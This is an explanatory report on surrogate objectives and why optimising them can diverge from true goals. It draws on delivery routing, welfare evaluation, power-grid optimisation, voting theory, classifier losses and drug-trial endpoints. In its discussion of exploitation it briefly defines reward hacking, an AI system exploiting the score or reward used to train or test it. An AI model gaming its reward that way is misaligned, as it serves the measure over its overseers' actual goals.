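# Surrogate Objectives, Robustness and Governance in Systems Driven by Optimisation

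## What is a surrogate objective, and what are robustness and governance meant to add?

A surrogate objective is a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of what the people responsible for it want. A school district may reward test scores when it wants learning, and central banks have targeted the money supply in the hope of controlling inflation. People use surrogates because they usually cannot write down, measure, compute or agree on everything they want. A surrogate leaves something out, and a process that searches hard for high scores tends to find decisions that score well but do badly on the part left out. Researchers in machine learning, economics, medicine, philosophy and operations research (the mathematics of planning and logistics) have all encountered this problem, often under different names.

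*Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) breaks optimisation into decisions, an objective and constraints. The decisions are the options open to someone, and the constraints rule some of them out, leaving a set *F*. The objective gives each option *x* in *F* a score *S*(*x*). A search procedure, usually a computer program, then looks for the option with the highest score, or the lowest if the score measures a cost. The procedure works the same way whatever *S* measures. As Laufer and colleagues point out, anyone who swaps "maximise" for "minimise" gets the worst option instead of the best, and can call that one optimal too.

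### A delivery route

Planning a parcel van's route is an example of an optimisation problem. *2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (Merchán, Arora and colleagues, 2022) describes training data from Amazon deliveries in five American metropolitan areas. An average route had 148 stops and took about eight hours, 3.6 of them in transit between stops. The decision is the order of the stops, and 148 stops allow more than 10^258 orders. The constraints are that the van visits every stop once, returns to its depot and keeps to any delivery times that customers have specified. Most routing research uses an explicit objective, such as total route time or the cost of running the vehicles.

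Suppose a delivery firm scores routes on driving time alone. Its managers also want parcels to arrive on time at a reasonable cost, nobody hurt on the road, and drivers who are not exhausted by the end of the shift. Together, these aims make up the true objective, which is what the people responsible for a system want it to achieve, whether or not they can state it. The full problem is to choose the best route by that true objective, with every relevant consequence and constraint included, down to the crash risk at each junction and the driver's tiredness in the eighth hour. Driving time is the surrogate objective, or surrogate, which many authors call a proxy.

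The gap is the difference between how the surrogate and the true objective rank or value decisions. *A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences* (Mesa, Montoya and colleagues, 2024) compares two orders of stops for one Amazon route. The quickest order its software found took 172 minutes of travel, and Amazon's own order took 177. The paper suggests that drivers or planners might defend the slower route as safer or easier, though it measures neither quality. Suppose crash risk and fatigue could be expressed as extra minutes, and take invented figures of 12 for the quick route and 4 for the slow one. The totals would be 184 and 181, so the slower route would be better. If both routes carried 12 extra minutes, the totals would be 184 and 189, and the surrogate would understate both totals but still pick the right route. Real figures would be hard to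 find and even harder for managers, drivers and pedestrians to agree on, which is much of the reason that a firm scores driving time instead.

Optimisation pressure is how strongly a process selects for high surrogate scores, for example through the number of options it searches or the length of its training. A dispatcher who sketches three routes and takes the quickest applies very little pressure. Modern software applies about as much as the problem allows. The University of Waterloo's *Amazon Zone Sticker*, a web page on these routes, reports computing the shortest possible tours for 1,107 Amazon test cases in an average of 142 seconds each. Computing time therefore cannot explain why Amazon and its drivers do not use these tours, a question the page raises.

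Some of the minutes that a solver saves may come from a turn across fast traffic or a skipped rest stop. The score then improves without a matching gain in the true objective, which is called exploitation. Exploitation need not be intended, since the solver works only from a table of travel times, with no representation of traffic. When an AI system exploits the score or reward that its developers use to train or test it, researchers call this reward hacking.

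A firm that notices an omission can try to add the missing value to the score. *A Bi-criterion Steiner Traveling Salesperson Problem with Time Windows* (2024) does this for electric delivery vehicles by minimising left turns as well as energy, because many crashes at American junctions happen during left turns. *Service Time Window Design in Last-Mile Delivery* (2025) does it for punctuality, and finds that making arrival times more dependable increases travel time. Safety is added less often. *Emerging Optimization Problems for Distribution in Same-day Delivery* (2024), a survey, lists the objectives of eleven pickup and delivery studies, including travel distance, delays and the number of requests served. Road safety and driver fatigue are not among the objectives listed, although one study balances courier satisfaction against customer satisfaction.

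Amazon tried a different repair in 2021. With the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, it ran a public competition to predict the order of stops that experienced drivers would choose, on the view that such drivers already take convenience, efficiency and safety into account. Mesa and colleagues compared two methods and found that patterns mined from past routes predicted the drivers' choices better than formulas for how tidy a route looks on a map. But a count of left turns is only a partial measure of safety, and a route that resembles past ones can repeat experienced drivers' bad habits as well as their good ones. Each repair narrows the gap between the surrogate and the real goal by introducing a new surrogate, which also differs from that goal.

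### Four uses of the word "surrogate"

Engineers, doctors and machine-learning researchers use the word "surrogate" in slightly different senses. Driving time is a surrogate in the sense defined above, an objective that replaces another.

In engineering, a surrogate is usually a fast model of a slow simulation. Simulating the airflow around a single wing shape can take hours, so a designer looking for the best shape simulates a few dozen, fits a quick formula to the results, searches the formula for promising shapes, runs the full simulation on those, and refits the formula. *Distributionally Robust Surrogate Optimal Control for High-Dimensional Systems* (2021) traces the popularity of the method to aerospace and describes the surrogate as an approximation of "the true objective function", which here means the output of the simulation. By the definition used in this report, the simulation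 is itself a surrogate for how the wing will behave in the air and whether the aircraft will be any good.

In medicine, a surrogate endpoint is a measurement that a clinical trial uses in place of the outcome that matters to patients. A trial of a heart drug might record blood pressure after three months, because it would take years for enough strokes and deaths to occur.

In machine learning, a surrogate loss is a penalty that a program minimises during training in place of the penalty of real interest, which is awkward to work with. Most training methods adjust a model by following a slope, making whichever small change lowers the penalty. Many penalties of real interest have no useful slope. *Scalable Decision Focused Learning via Online Trainable Surrogates* (2025) includes a test problem that rounds the prediction error down to a whole number of steps and adds a fixed penalty for each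 step. A slightly better prediction therefore usually receives the same penalty, so the training method has no slope to follow. A smooth surrogate loss supplies one. The paper evaluates its surrogate by the quality of the resulting decisions and by how often training has to call the original solver, which takes a lot of computation. Laufer and colleagues note, however, that developers sometimes choose a loss simply because it is easy to compute with.

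In all four uses, someone replaces a quantity that is hard to use with an easier one, chooses between options using the replacement, and still cares about the original. The uses differ in how easily anyone can check the result against the original. The wing designer can rerun the full simulation and knows in advance how much computing that takes. The machine-learning researcher can often calculate the original objective on fresh data in minutes, while the medical researcher may have to wait a decade. The delivery firm may never be able to check completely, because nobody has written down its true objective. The arguments about robustness and governance mostly concern this last case, which is the hardest.

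### Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and surrogation

Two older sayings describe what happens to a measure once people act on it. The more famous one comes from the British economist Charles Goodhart, at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975. In the early 1970s central banks had begun to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each country usually chose the measure of money that had shown the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and those for the chosen measures seemed to have done so worst. Goodhart remarked that any statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." His own account, reposted online as *Goodhart's law* (2018), describes the remark as a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. Most people now quote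 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion from studying social programmes. In a 1976 paper, published in a journal in 1979, he wrote that the more people rely on a social statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits Campbell with the earlier discovery and treats the two discoveries as independent.

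Campbell's sentence contains two claims, and he illustrates both with police clearance rates, the share of crimes that a force solves. Officers under pressure to raise the rate could corrupt the number by declining to record a complaint until they had solved it. They could also corrupt justice itself by arranging a lighter sentence for a burglar who confessed to many other burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed.

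Surrogation occurs when people come to mistake the measure for the goal. Neither law requires this, since an officer who leaves complaints off the books may know that the streets are no safer. The accounting researchers Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler coined the term in 2012. They found that managers treated a performance measure as if it were the strategy behind it, even when raising the measure worked against the strategy. Incentive pay increased surrogation, though less so when the pay was based on several measures. Surrogation persisted when the researchers removed the incentive, so greed cannot be the whole explanation.

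At the delivery firm, Campbell's law would cover drivers who skip their breaks but log them anyway to match the planned time. Surrogation would cover a depot manager who hears that a route is dangerous and replies that it cannot be a bad route because it is the fastest. Neither Goodhart's law nor Campbell's law fits the solver well, because both describe people who respond to being measured. A solver that picks a risky route from a fixed table of travel times exploits the gap between the surrogate and the real objective, even though nobody is manipulating the measure. Many writers now apply "Goodhart's law" to this case too, which is convenient but hides the fact that removing the incentive to cheat would not help.

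### Surrogacy, robustness and governance

Responses to the gap can be divided into three jobs: choosing a problem that somebody can solve (surrogacy), limiting and testing for the harm that the gap can do (robustness), and correcting what remains (governance). This division is an organising scheme, not an established theory. It has no recognised originator, makes no predictions of its own, and competes with other ways of dividing the work. Manheim, for instance, names two problems in building better metrics, the first of which is specifying metrics closer to the true goals.

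Under surrogacy, the firm decides what to score, what to treat as a constraint and what to leave out. For example, if the firm handles fatigue with a ten-hour cap on shifts, the software will reject an eleven-hour shift, but the cap does not make it favour seven hours over ten. Laufer and colleagues observe that optimal solutions tend to "bump up against" constraints of this kind. If long shifts let the firm run fewer vans, its drivers can expect to work close to ten hours.

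A system is robust if it still serves its true objective tolerably well when the surrogate is wrong or conditions change. The firm could make its software more robust by optimising the score less strictly. For example, it might accept any route within five minutes of the fastest and let the driver choose, and all the routes that Mesa and colleagues timed would then qualify. It could also do robustness testing, a deliberate search, before or during use, for conditions in which the system serves its surrogate but fails its true objective. Testers would run the software for icy mornings, for streets beside a school at closing time and for drivers new to the area, and look for routes with excellent times that an experienced driver would refuse. They would need the driver's judgement because scoring the routes on driving time again would not reveal the problem.

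Governance consists of the roles, rules and powers by which people choose, monitor, contest, revise or withdraw an objective and the system that pursues it. At the firm, it would include a driver's right to refuse a route, a safety manager with the authority to change the score, and someone outside the depot who reads the crash reports. Governance helps establish facts that the mathematics does not contain. Laufer and colleagues imagine a shirt company that minimises the cost of its cloth and so switches to a factory with dangerous working conditions. The formula would be the same whether labour conditions were left out carelessly or deliberately, so only evidence about the people who wrote it can show which happened. This is one reason Laufer and colleagues want organisations to document their use of optimisation so that others can audit it. Governance also addresses whose interests count.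 A pedestrian bears some of the risk of a fast route but has no contract with the firm, and testing cannot determine how many minutes saved would justify that risk.

Surrogate objectives, robustness and governance overlap. A legal limit on driving hours, for example, belongs to all three, because legislators set it, the routing software applies it as a constraint, and it protects drivers when the software's travel times are wrong.

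## Why can the full problem not be solved as it stands?

To optimise its true objective directly, a delivery firm would have to write that objective down, measure how well each route serves it, compute the best route, and get the people affected to agree that the objective is the right one. Any of these steps can fail even if the others succeed. Faster computers and more data help a great deal with computing the route, somewhat with writing down the objective and measuring routes against it, and very little with getting agreement.

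### Writing it down

Lawyers and economists have worked on a version of this difficulty for decades. A company hiring a worker would ideally sign a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that fixes the worker's reward for every action in every possible state of the world. In practice nobody can write one. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a deal to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. This seemingly complete deal leaves out exceptions the parties presumably intended, such as for a hurricane that wipes out the crop or for peas that arrive rotten.

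The paper compares contracts with reward functions, the formulas that score each action an AI system could take in each situation. Designers want a reward function to be right in every situation, but they fall short for much the same reasons as people who draft contracts.

| Cause | In a contract | In a reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen contingencies | The parties do not think of every circumstance that matters | The designers do not think of every side effect |
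| Drafting cost | Finding and wording further terms costs more than the parties will spend | Finding and coding for further situations costs more than the designers will spend |
| Nothing to enforce or implement | No court can verify the fact at reasonable cost, or nobody can describe it unambiguously | No known training method can learn the reward that the designers want |

The last row covers things that people value and can recognise but cannot define precisely. A firm might like to pay its drivers for courtesy in traffic, but no court could verify that they had been courteous. Developers of self-driving cars can reward a car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but it is much harder to reward it for making room for other drivers.

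Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a case from earlier AI safety research. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and is rewarded only for moving them. Later somebody puts a vase of water in its path, and the robot knocks it over. A human mover with an equally incomplete contract would walk round the vase, because law and custom fill in what the contract leaves out. The designers could add a penalty for breaking vases, or for any change to the room. But the boxes might hold equipment that doctors urgently need for trauma patients, in which case the vase would not matter. Or the patients might hold the vase sacred and believe that breaking it would make their recovery less likely. The right penalty depends on circumstances that the designers would also have to specify.

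Some gaps in contracts are deliberate. Two parties who expect to know more next year may sign a short contract and plan to renegotiate it, or leave a question open for a judge who will have better information when a dispute arises. AI designers do something similar when they release a system with a rough reward and plan to revise it, at the risk of some harm in the meantime. People also leave things out of contracts strategically, for example to avoid revealing what they know. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge that the comparison is looser here, since designers do not bargain with their machines. The closest parallel they offer is a training method that hides some information from a learning system so that it copes better with unfamiliar data.

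More data removes part of this obstacle. Designers can train a system on examples of human choices instead of writing every rule by hand, which saves drafting work. A robot run by a present-day language model would probably avoid the vase without special instructions, because the model has learned from so much human writing. The sacred vase and the trauma patients are harder cases, and no record of past choices covers a situation that nobody has met. More computing power alone does not help, since it makes the system better at pursuing whatever reward the designers wrote.

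### Measuring it

Some objectives are easy to write down but take years to observe. In the 1980s California launched Greater Avenues to Independence (GAIN), a programme to move welfare recipients into work. Evaluators ran a randomised trial in six counties and tracked employment, earnings and welfare payments for nine years. Officials who wanted to know the long-term effect before deciding whether to expand the programme would have had to wait those nine years.

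Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, tested whether the first six quarters of data could have replaced the full nine years. Their method combines two sets of records. The trial records show who entered the programme and how they fared early on, but not how they fared later. The other records cover different people, and show early and late outcomes without showing who entered a programme. From these other records the researchers calculate a surrogate index, the average late outcome *Y* among people with early outcomes *s* and background *x*:

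*μ*(*s*, *x*) = E[*Y* | *S* = *s*, *X* = *x*]

They then calculate the index for everyone in the trial and compare the programme group with the control group. Suppose a programme raises early employment by 10 percentage points. If a 10-point difference in early employment goes with a 4-point difference in long-run employment elsewhere, the estimated long-run effect is 4 points.

For the test, Athey and colleagues treated Riverside County as the trial and set aside its late outcomes. The other records came from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego. The six-quarter index gave estimates close to Riverside's actual long-run effects, and for average employment it cut the standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, by 35 per cent.

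The method depends on a fair comparison between the trial's groups and on two strong assumptions. The first, called surrogacy, is that the programme affects the late outcome only through the early outcomes the researchers measured. The second is that the link between early and late outcomes is the same in both sets of records. Nobody can test surrogacy without the late outcomes, and Athey and colleagues could check it only because the nine years had already passed.

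Surrogacy-based estimates can be badly wrong. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) applies a standard index to a large American trial of job training for disadvantaged young people. The trainees earned less at first because they were in training instead of at work. In ordinary records, people who earn little early on also tend to earn little later, probably in part because of differences in ability. The index therefore treated the trainees' low early earnings as a sign of low later earnings, and substantially underestimated the programme's effect in the fourth year. Riverside may have been an easier case. According to *The Informativeness of Combined Experimental and Observational Data under Dynamic Selection* (2024), the county urged people to accept any available job, and the gains came early and then faded.

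Online platforms face the same problem with far more data. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Large platforms run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year, most lasting between three days and three months, though the companies care about results over quarters or years. When Facebook began to send only relevant notifications, users at first spent less time on the site than a comparison group, but after a year they were spending more. The experts thought such reversals were rare, and in 95 per cent of 200 Netflix experiments the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months. The experts still concluded that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment.

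Better records of past programmes can therefore improve the guess, and Athey and colleagues propose a library of early indicators that have predicted later outcomes in several studies. But more computing power cannot shorten the wait. Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they want to know whether a drug prolongs life.

### Computing it

Grid operators can state much of what they want as a formula, but they have struggled to solve it in time. They must decide how much each power station should generate to meet demand at the lowest cost without overloading the lines. Engineers call the full version of this problem alternating-current (AC) optimal power flow. FERC's *optimal power flow and formulation papers*, a web page from the American energy regulator, traced the problem to a 1962 formulation by Carpentier and reported that, about 50 years later, nobody had a fast, robust way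 to solve it. *Bus Type Switching to Reduce Bound Violations in AC Power Flow* (2025) explains that power markets often clear every 5 to 15 minutes, which leaves operators little time.

Operators therefore commonly solve a linear approximation called the direct-current (DC) optimal power flow. The name refers only to the simpler equations, as the grid still carries alternating current. The operator still minimises the cost of generation, but the constraints no longer describe the grid accurately. As Baker (2019) explains in *Solutions of DC OPF are Never AC Feasible*, the approximation ignores the energy that lines lose as heat, fixes the size of the voltage at the same standard level everywhere, and leaves out reactive power. Reactive power flows back and forth between the grid and equipment such as motors, delivering no net energy but helping to hold up the voltage.

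It also straightens a curve. The voltage at each point on the grid rises and falls many times a second, and power flows from points where this wave runs slightly ahead to points where it lags. If *δ* is the size of the lead, measured as an angle, and *x* is the line's reactance (its opposition to alternating current), the flow on a line without losses is

*f* = sin(*δ*) / *x*

The DC model uses *f* = *δ* / *x* instead. At 10 degrees the two differ by about half a per cent. At 30 degrees, which Baker gives as the usual upper limit, the DC figure is about 5 per cent too high.

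Straight-line constraints make the problem much easier. With a suitable cost formula, a solver can keep moving to cheaper plans, and once no small change lowers the cost, it has found the cheapest plan. With curved constraints, it may stop at a plan that is cheaper than similar plans but more expensive than a very different one. Bienstock and Verma (2015) proved in *Strong NP-hardness of AC power flows feasibility* that even deciding whether any workable plan exists is "strongly NP-hard". No known method can decide every case in a time that stays manageable as the grid grows, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

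Bienstock and Verma's proof uses a small network of five connection points that works like a switch, carrying either less than 0.16 units of power or at least 0.77. They join many copies so that the grid can meet a certain demand only if a difficult logic puzzle has a solution, with high flow representing "true" and low flow "false". Replacing the sine with a straight line removes the high-flow option, and so removes the yes-or-no choice. The proof holds even for a grid without losses, and *AC-Feasibility on Tree Networks is NP-Hard* (2014) extends the hardness result to networks without loops.

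Baker proved under mild assumptions that a DC plan never satisfies the AC equations, mainly because the plan generates exactly as much power as customers use, while a real grid must generate more to cover its losses. Operators therefore adjust the plan before they use it. Johnson and Shin (2026), in *Quantifying the Cost of Restoring AC Feasibility for Approximate Optimal Power Flow*, estimated the smallest adjustment that would work on a collection of standard test grids. On average, it changed the output of generators with 15.6 per cent of total capacity and left costs 1.10 per cent above those of the AC solution, though operators' own methods may cost more.

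Computing power has already removed much of this obstacle. Johnson and Shin cite an AC problem with 78,484 connection points that a graphics processor solved in about 16 seconds, compared with 390 seconds on a conventional processor. Johnson, Lauinger and colleagues (2025), in *ExaModelsPower.jl*, found speedups of up to a hundredfold on large problems at moderate precision, but the gains were less consistent at high precision. The solvers also do not guarantee the cheapest plan overall, and deciding at the same time which power stations to switch on remains an open problem. The AC model also needs more accurate data about the grid. Even so, the old explanation that the AC problem takes too long is much weaker than when the regulator wrote its page.

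### Agreeing on it

Suppose the delivery firm could describe, measure and compute everything. It would still have to decide whose idea of a good route to use. The natural answer is to ask everyone affected and combine their views, but in 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings meets a short list of reasonable conditions. The method must turn the individuals' rankings into one group ranking that is consistent, so that if the group puts A above B and B above C, it also puts A above C. Arrow's conditions are these:

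- The method works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone puts one option above another, the group does too.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always prevail, whatever everyone else wants.

No method satisfies all four when there are at least two people and at least three options. Majority voting illustrates the problem. Suppose a manager, a local resident and a driver are choosing between a fast route, a safe route and an easy route with few awkward stops.

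| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Fast | Safe | Easy |
| Resident | Safe | Easy | Fast |
| Driver | Easy | Fast | Safe |

The manager and the driver prefer the fast route to the safe one, the manager and the resident prefer the safe route to the easy one, and the resident and the driver prefer the easy route to the fast one. Each comparison produces a two-to-one majority, but the majorities form a cycle, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the route. If the three vote on fast against safe and then put the winner against easy, easy wins. If they start with safe against easy, fast wins, and if they start with easy against fast, safe wins.

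A points system avoids the circle but breaks another condition. If a first choice earns two points and a second choice earns one, all three routes tie on three points. If the resident then moves easy from second place to last but still prefers safe to fast, the score for fast rises to four while safe stays on three. The group now ranks fast above safe, although nobody has changed their mind about those two.

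Arrow's theorem requires the method to handle every possible set of rankings. Many real sets cause no trouble, so groups can sometimes agree, and not every vote ends in a circle. If the three were choosing a speed limit, and each preferred limits closer to their own favourite, majority voting would give a consistent ranking.

Arrow's theorem holds even if everyone reports their preferences honestly. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, attributes it partly to "incentive compatibility", the requirement that people do best by reporting their preferences honestly, but Arrow's conditions include no such requirement. Strategic voting is the subject of a separate result, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

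Eckersley is more convincing in pointing out that Arrow's framework does not compare the strength of one person's preferences with another's. With a common scale, such as the extra minutes that stood for fatigue and crash risk in the delivery example, the theorem would no longer apply. Britain's National Health Service uses something like this in quality-adjusted life years, which weight each year of life by its quality. But people would still have to agree on the scale. Eckersley adds that even one person's principles can conflict with each other. For instance, philosophers have proved that no complete ranking of possible populations can satisfy several widely held principles about total wellbeing, average wellbeing and the avoidance of suffering at once.

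Surveys or better evidence about which routes are dangerous might reveal more agreement than people expected. But the theorem still applies however much data or computing power is available, because it already assumes that everyone's complete ranking is known.

### Choosing a formulation

Because of these obstacles, somebody has to decide what to put in the formula and what to leave out. Laufer and colleagues identify six problems that people tend to neglect when making this decision.

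Designers may misspecify values, for example by putting safety above everything else, which would lead a carmaker to build a car that never moves. They may also draw the boundaries of a decision badly, as when a transport authority sets road tolls and the number of carpool lanes separately, although each affects the traffic that the other is meant to manage. They may overlook people with different goals, so that a company board without union members spends earnings on dividends when a board with them might have raised pay. Finally, they may measure the wrong thing. One American health algorithm predicted patients' future costs instead of their needs, and recommended too little care for Black patients because they had historically had less access to care.

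The remaining two problems concern the answer. Designers may solve an easier version of the problem without saying how far its solution could be from the best one. An operator would do this by calling a DC plan "optimal" without mentioning the adjustments. People may also treat "optimal" as a moral justification. As Laufer and colleagues point out, any decision is the optimal solution to some problem, so a manager who has already chosen a route can work backwards to a set of options and a score that make it optimal.

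Even designers who avoid all these mistakes have to make value judgements. Laufer and colleagues imagine a city that cares about both money and access to transport. It could hire private companies that maximise profit while providing a required level of access to poor neighbourhoods, or it could set up a public agency that maximises access within a budget. Both options include money and access, but the companies treat access as a constraint, like the delivery firm's cap on shifts, so only the agency has a reason to provide more than the minimum.

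## When does a good score on the surrogate mean a good decision?

A surrogate can be wrong about every option and still lead to the best choice, as driving time did when both delivery routes carried the same hidden risk. In machine learning, researchers can sometimes prove that a surrogate will lead to good decisions, and in medicine and engineering they have worked out what evidence would justify relying on one. In all three fields, a strong correlation between the surrogate and the true objective is not enough.

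### Training a classifier

The best-understood case is sorting things into two classes, such as parcels that will arrive late and parcels that will not. The aim is to make as few mistakes as possible, but *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds* (2025) notes that minimising mistakes directly is a combinatorial problem. Most programs therefore minimise a surrogate loss instead, usually a convex one, for which any local minimum is also a global minimum.

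Suppose the program gives each parcel a score *α* and predicts "late" if the score is positive and "on time" if it is negative. Let *z* equal *α* for parcels that turn out late and −*α* for parcels that turn out on time, so that *z* is positive whenever the prediction was right. A popular surrogate, the hinge loss, is

*φ*(*z*) = max(0, 1 − *z*)

Suppose 80 per cent of a group of parcels that look identical to the program arrive late. Predicting "late" for all of them is wrong 20 per cent of the time, and predicting "on time" is wrong 80 per cent of the time. If the program gives them all a score of *α*, the average hinge loss is 0.8*φ*(*α*) + 0.2*φ*(−*α*). This is lowest at *α* = 1, where it equals 0.4, and any negative score gives an average above 1. Minimising the hinge loss therefore leads the program to predict "late", which is wrong less often.

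A loss is classification-calibrated if this works for every group that is not split exactly in half. Let *η* be the share of the group that arrives late, *H*(*η*) the lowest average loss any score can achieve, and *H*⁻(*η*) the lowest a score with the wrong sign can achieve. Calibration requires *H*⁻(*η*) > *H*(*η*) whenever *η* ≠ ½. The lecture notes *Chapter 12 Convex Relexation of ERM* give this definition, with the hinge loss as an example. A similar-looking loss, max(0, −*z*), is not calibrated. A program could bring it almost to zero by giving every parcel a tiny score of either sign, so we could not judge the predictions from a loss near zero.

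Calibration guarantees the right answer when the loss is as low as it can go. Real training stops short of that, and Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, worked out how much the shortfall matters. Let *R*(*f*) be the error rate of a classifier *f* and *R*\* the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve, and define *R*<sub>*φ*</sub>(*f*) and *R*<sub>*φ*</sub>\* in the same way for the surrogate loss. Then

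*ψ*(*R*(*f*) − *R*\*) ≤ *R*<sub>*φ*</sub>(*f*) − *R*<sub>*φ*</sub>\*

where *ψ* is a function that depends on the loss. If the loss is calibrated, a shrinking right-hand side forces the excess error towards zero. For the hinge loss *ψ*(*θ*) = *θ*, so a classifier whose average hinge loss is within 0.02 of the minimum makes at most 2 percentage points more mistakes than the best possible classifier. For the squared loss (1 − *z*)², *ψ*(*θ*) = *θ*², and the same shortfall of 0.02 allows about 14 extra points.

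This is about as strong as a guarantee for a surrogate gets, but it has conditions. The true objective has to be the error rate, which counts every mistake equally, so the guarantee would not suit a firm that minds a late vaccine more than a late T-shirt. Both sides of the inequality have to refer to the same population of parcels, so a program trained on summer deliveries has no guarantee in winter. Both sides are also averages over that whole population, and a low loss on the training examples is only evidence about those averages. The bound compares the program with the best possible classifier. A program limited to simple rules may never get close to the minimum loss, and the bound then allows many mistakes however well the training went.

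### Choosing an endpoint for a drug trial

Doctors have no formula that connects a blood test to a patient's survival, so they need evidence in place of a proof. The biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a standard for it in 1989, which Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, describe as pioneering work based on hypothesis testing. By Prentice's criterion, a surrogate endpoint is valid if a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it affects the true endpoint. To check this, researchers ask whether the surrogate predicts the true endpoint, and whether it captures the treatment's whole effect. If it does, then once they know a patient's surrogate *S*, knowing the treatment *Z* does not improve their prediction of the true outcome *T*:

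P(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*T* | *S*)

This is essentially the surrogacy assumption behind the index that Athey and colleagues used for job training. A correlation between *S* and *T* does not establish it.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial showed how much the difference between a good surrogate score and a good decision can matter. People recovering from a heart attack often have extra heartbeats, and those who have many are more likely to die suddenly. By the 1980s, many doctors prescribed drugs that suppress these extra beats, hoping to prevent deaths. The trial, which began enrolling patients in 1987, tested whether the drugs did prevent deaths, using the extra beats as the surrogate for choosing patients. Investigators first gave patients the drugs openly, and admitted to the main comparison those whose extra beats a drug had suppressed. They then randomly assigned these patients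 to a drug that had suppressed the beats or to a placebo.

In April 1989 the investigators stopped using two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on one of these drugs had died (8.3 per cent), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 per cent), according to the final report on the two drugs in 1991. Deaths from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, numbered 43 on the drugs and 16 on placebo. The investigators continued with a third drug, moricizine, but later stopped that too after an excess of early deaths.

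The drugs probably disturbed the heart's electrical signals in a way that occasionally set off a fatal rhythm. Suppose, for illustration, that untreated patients have an 8 per cent risk of death if they have many extra beats and a 4 per cent risk if they have few. A drug that removes the extra beats but adds 6 points of risk by another route leaves its patients with a 10 per cent risk. Extra beats still predict death among untreated patients as well as before. Prentice's condition fails because patients with few extra beats have a 10 per cent risk if they take the drug and a 4 per cent risk if they don't.

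Drug developers still rely heavily on surrogates. *Methods for Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints for Health Technology Assessment Decision Making* (Bujkiewicz, Ciani and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that surrogates supported about 60 per cent of the new drugs that the American regulator approved over two decades, some through an accelerated route that requires later trials. Most of these surrogates lacked high-level evidence. The paper is a good-practice report for ISPOR, an international society for health economics, and is meant for agencies that decide whether a health system should pay for a treatment. It sorts the evidence for a surrogate into three levels.

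| Level of evidence | What researchers need to show | Heart-rhythm drugs before the trial |
|---|---|---|
| 3. Biological plausibility | The disease process gives a reason to expect the link | Yes, since a disordered rhythm can kill |
| 2. Individual-level association | Patients with better surrogates have better outcomes | Yes, since patients with fewer extra beats lived longer |
| 1. Trial-level association | Across several randomised trials, the treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome | No |

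Bujkiewicz and colleagues treat plausibility as necessary but not sufficient, and consider the trial-level association the most important for these decisions. To estimate it, researchers compare treatment effects on the surrogate with treatment effects on the outcome across many trials. They should allow for sampling error in both effects and for the correlation between them, because simpler regressions can give biased results and make the link look more certain than it is. They can then calculate the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest improvement in the surrogate that predicts a worthwhile improvement in the outcome. If a new drug improves the surrogate by less than this, an agency has little reason to expect a benefit.

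Agencies disagree about how strong the association must be. Only Germany's agency sets a minimum correlation, while guidance for England's agency focuses on how uncertain the predictions are. Several agencies advise against applying a link found for one treatment or group of patients to another. A link may also hold in trials against a placebo but fail in trials against another drug. In cancer, for example, delaying tumour growth may not lengthen life if patients who relapse then receive an effective second treatment. Agencies therefore often ask companies to calculate what a drug would be worth if it did not extend survival.

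To meet the trial-level standard, researchers need many completed trials of similar treatments, each long enough to measure the outcome that the surrogate is meant to replace. For a rare disease or the first drug of its kind, those trials do not exist. Bujkiewicz and colleagues suggest statistical models that cautiously use data from related drugs and diseases, but a new class of drug can harm patients in ways that no earlier class did.

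### Letting a model stand in for an experiment

A chemist looking for a better catalyst can usually check a surrogate much sooner than a doctor can, because the surrogate is a model that predicts experimental results and the chemist can always run a few of the experiments. Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, ask how many experiments are needed, and on which candidates. In their set-up, a model scores a pool of *N* candidates and the search picks the highest scorer, which they call the champion. The regret is the true value of the best candidate in the pool minus that of the champion.

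Researchers commonly judge such models by *R*², a measure of how closely predictions match real values, where 1 is perfect. Ma and Zhao prove that a model can have an *R*² arbitrarily close to 1 and still choose the worst candidate. For example, if half of 1,000 candidates are worth 1 and half are worth 0, a model could predict every value correctly except for one worthless candidate, which it scores at 1.1. The model would choose that candidate despite having an *R*² of 0.995. A model that multiplied every true value by ten would have a very poor *R*² but still choose a best candidate.

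Good decisions depend on how the model orders candidates. Ma and Zhao call a model rank-preserving if it never reverses two candidates whose true values differ by more than *ε*. They prove that this condition holds if and only if the model's choice from every possible pool is within *ε* of the best. A model that reverses such a pair will pick the worse candidate from a pool containing only those two, and so miss the best by more than *ε*. If the model reverses no such pair, no candidate in any pool can beat its choice by more than *ε*.

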